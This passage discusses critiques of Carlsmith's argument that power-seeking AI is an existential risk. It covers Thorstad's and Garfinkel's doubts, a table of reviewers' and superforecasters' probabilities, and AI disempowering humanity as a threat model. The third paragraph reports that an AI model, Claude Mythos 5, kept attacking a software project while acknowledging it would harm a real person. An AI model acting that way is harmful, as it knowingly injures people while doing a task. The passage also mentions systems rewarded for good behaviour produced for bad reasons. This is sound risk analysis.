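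If companies do exaggerate what AI can do, a catastrophe is less likely for now. But exaggerating may also persuade customers to trust AI with work it can't do safely. O'Sullivan's criticism is stronger against the claim that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does. If superintelligence isn't inevitable, developers have a weaker excuse for building it before someone else does.

### Doubts about the premises

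In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that some misalignment may go undetected, but denies that anyone has shown it would be severe enough to matter. For example, a system that overvalues green tea might still care enough about people to leave them in charge. To be dangerous in Carlsmith's sense, it would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed the loss.

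Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, since Claude Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that its attack on a software project would harm a real person, yet continued the attack. But that attack was far less serious than an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad can still fairly ask for evidence of more severe misalignment.

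Garfinkel raised a similar doubt in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He thought it unclear whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes or like exploding trousers, which anyone can make by filling the pockets with gunpowder but no sensible way of making trousers produces by accident. He added that human evolution often rewarded violence, whereas AI developers would almost never reward it. Carlsmith replied that he worried more about developers rewarding good behaviour that a system had produced for bad reasons.

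Both doubts are mainly about whether dangerous systems are easy to build by accident. Garfinkel largely agreed with Carlsmith's account of deployment. Carlsmith's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed Garfinkel's views more than any other part of the report.

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the reviewers' probabilities, and *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) adds the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Nobody estimated the chance of deployment separately, but multiplying the probabilities of three premises roughly gives it. The "all three" column shows the chance that, if sufficiently powerful systems become possible by 2070, people will have strong incentives to build them, dangerous ones will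 be much easier to build than safe ones and still attractive to deploy, and deployed ones will do more than $1 trillion of damage.

| Forecaster | Strong incentives | Dangerous systems easier to build and attractive | Over $1 trillion of damage | All three | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.006% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
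| Superforecasters | 90% | 58% | 25% | 13% | 1% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 40% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 65% | 21% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 80% | 40% | 65% | 21% | 5% |
| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 63% | 22% | 9% |
| Wallace | 80% | 30% | 95% | 23% | 2% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 80% | 34% | 12% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 90% | 61% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 90% | 61% | 65% |

The table leaves out two anonymous reviewers and Soares, who combined several premises and put the overall risk above 77%. Apart from Thorstad, the forecasters differ about tenfold on the three premises together and more than a hundredfold on the overall risk. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when powerful AI will arrive and whether people can regain control. Aschenbrenner gave the same three figures as Carlsmith, but his overall estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's. The superforecasters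 were more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would be easier to build and still attractive, but gave only a 5% chance that the resulting failures would disempower humanity.

These numbers are rough. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and multiplying the probabilities of many premises may give too low an estimate. For example, the superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, but their medians for the premises multiply to about 0.2%. All the forecasts date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't reflect the incidents of 2026 or the companies' response to them.
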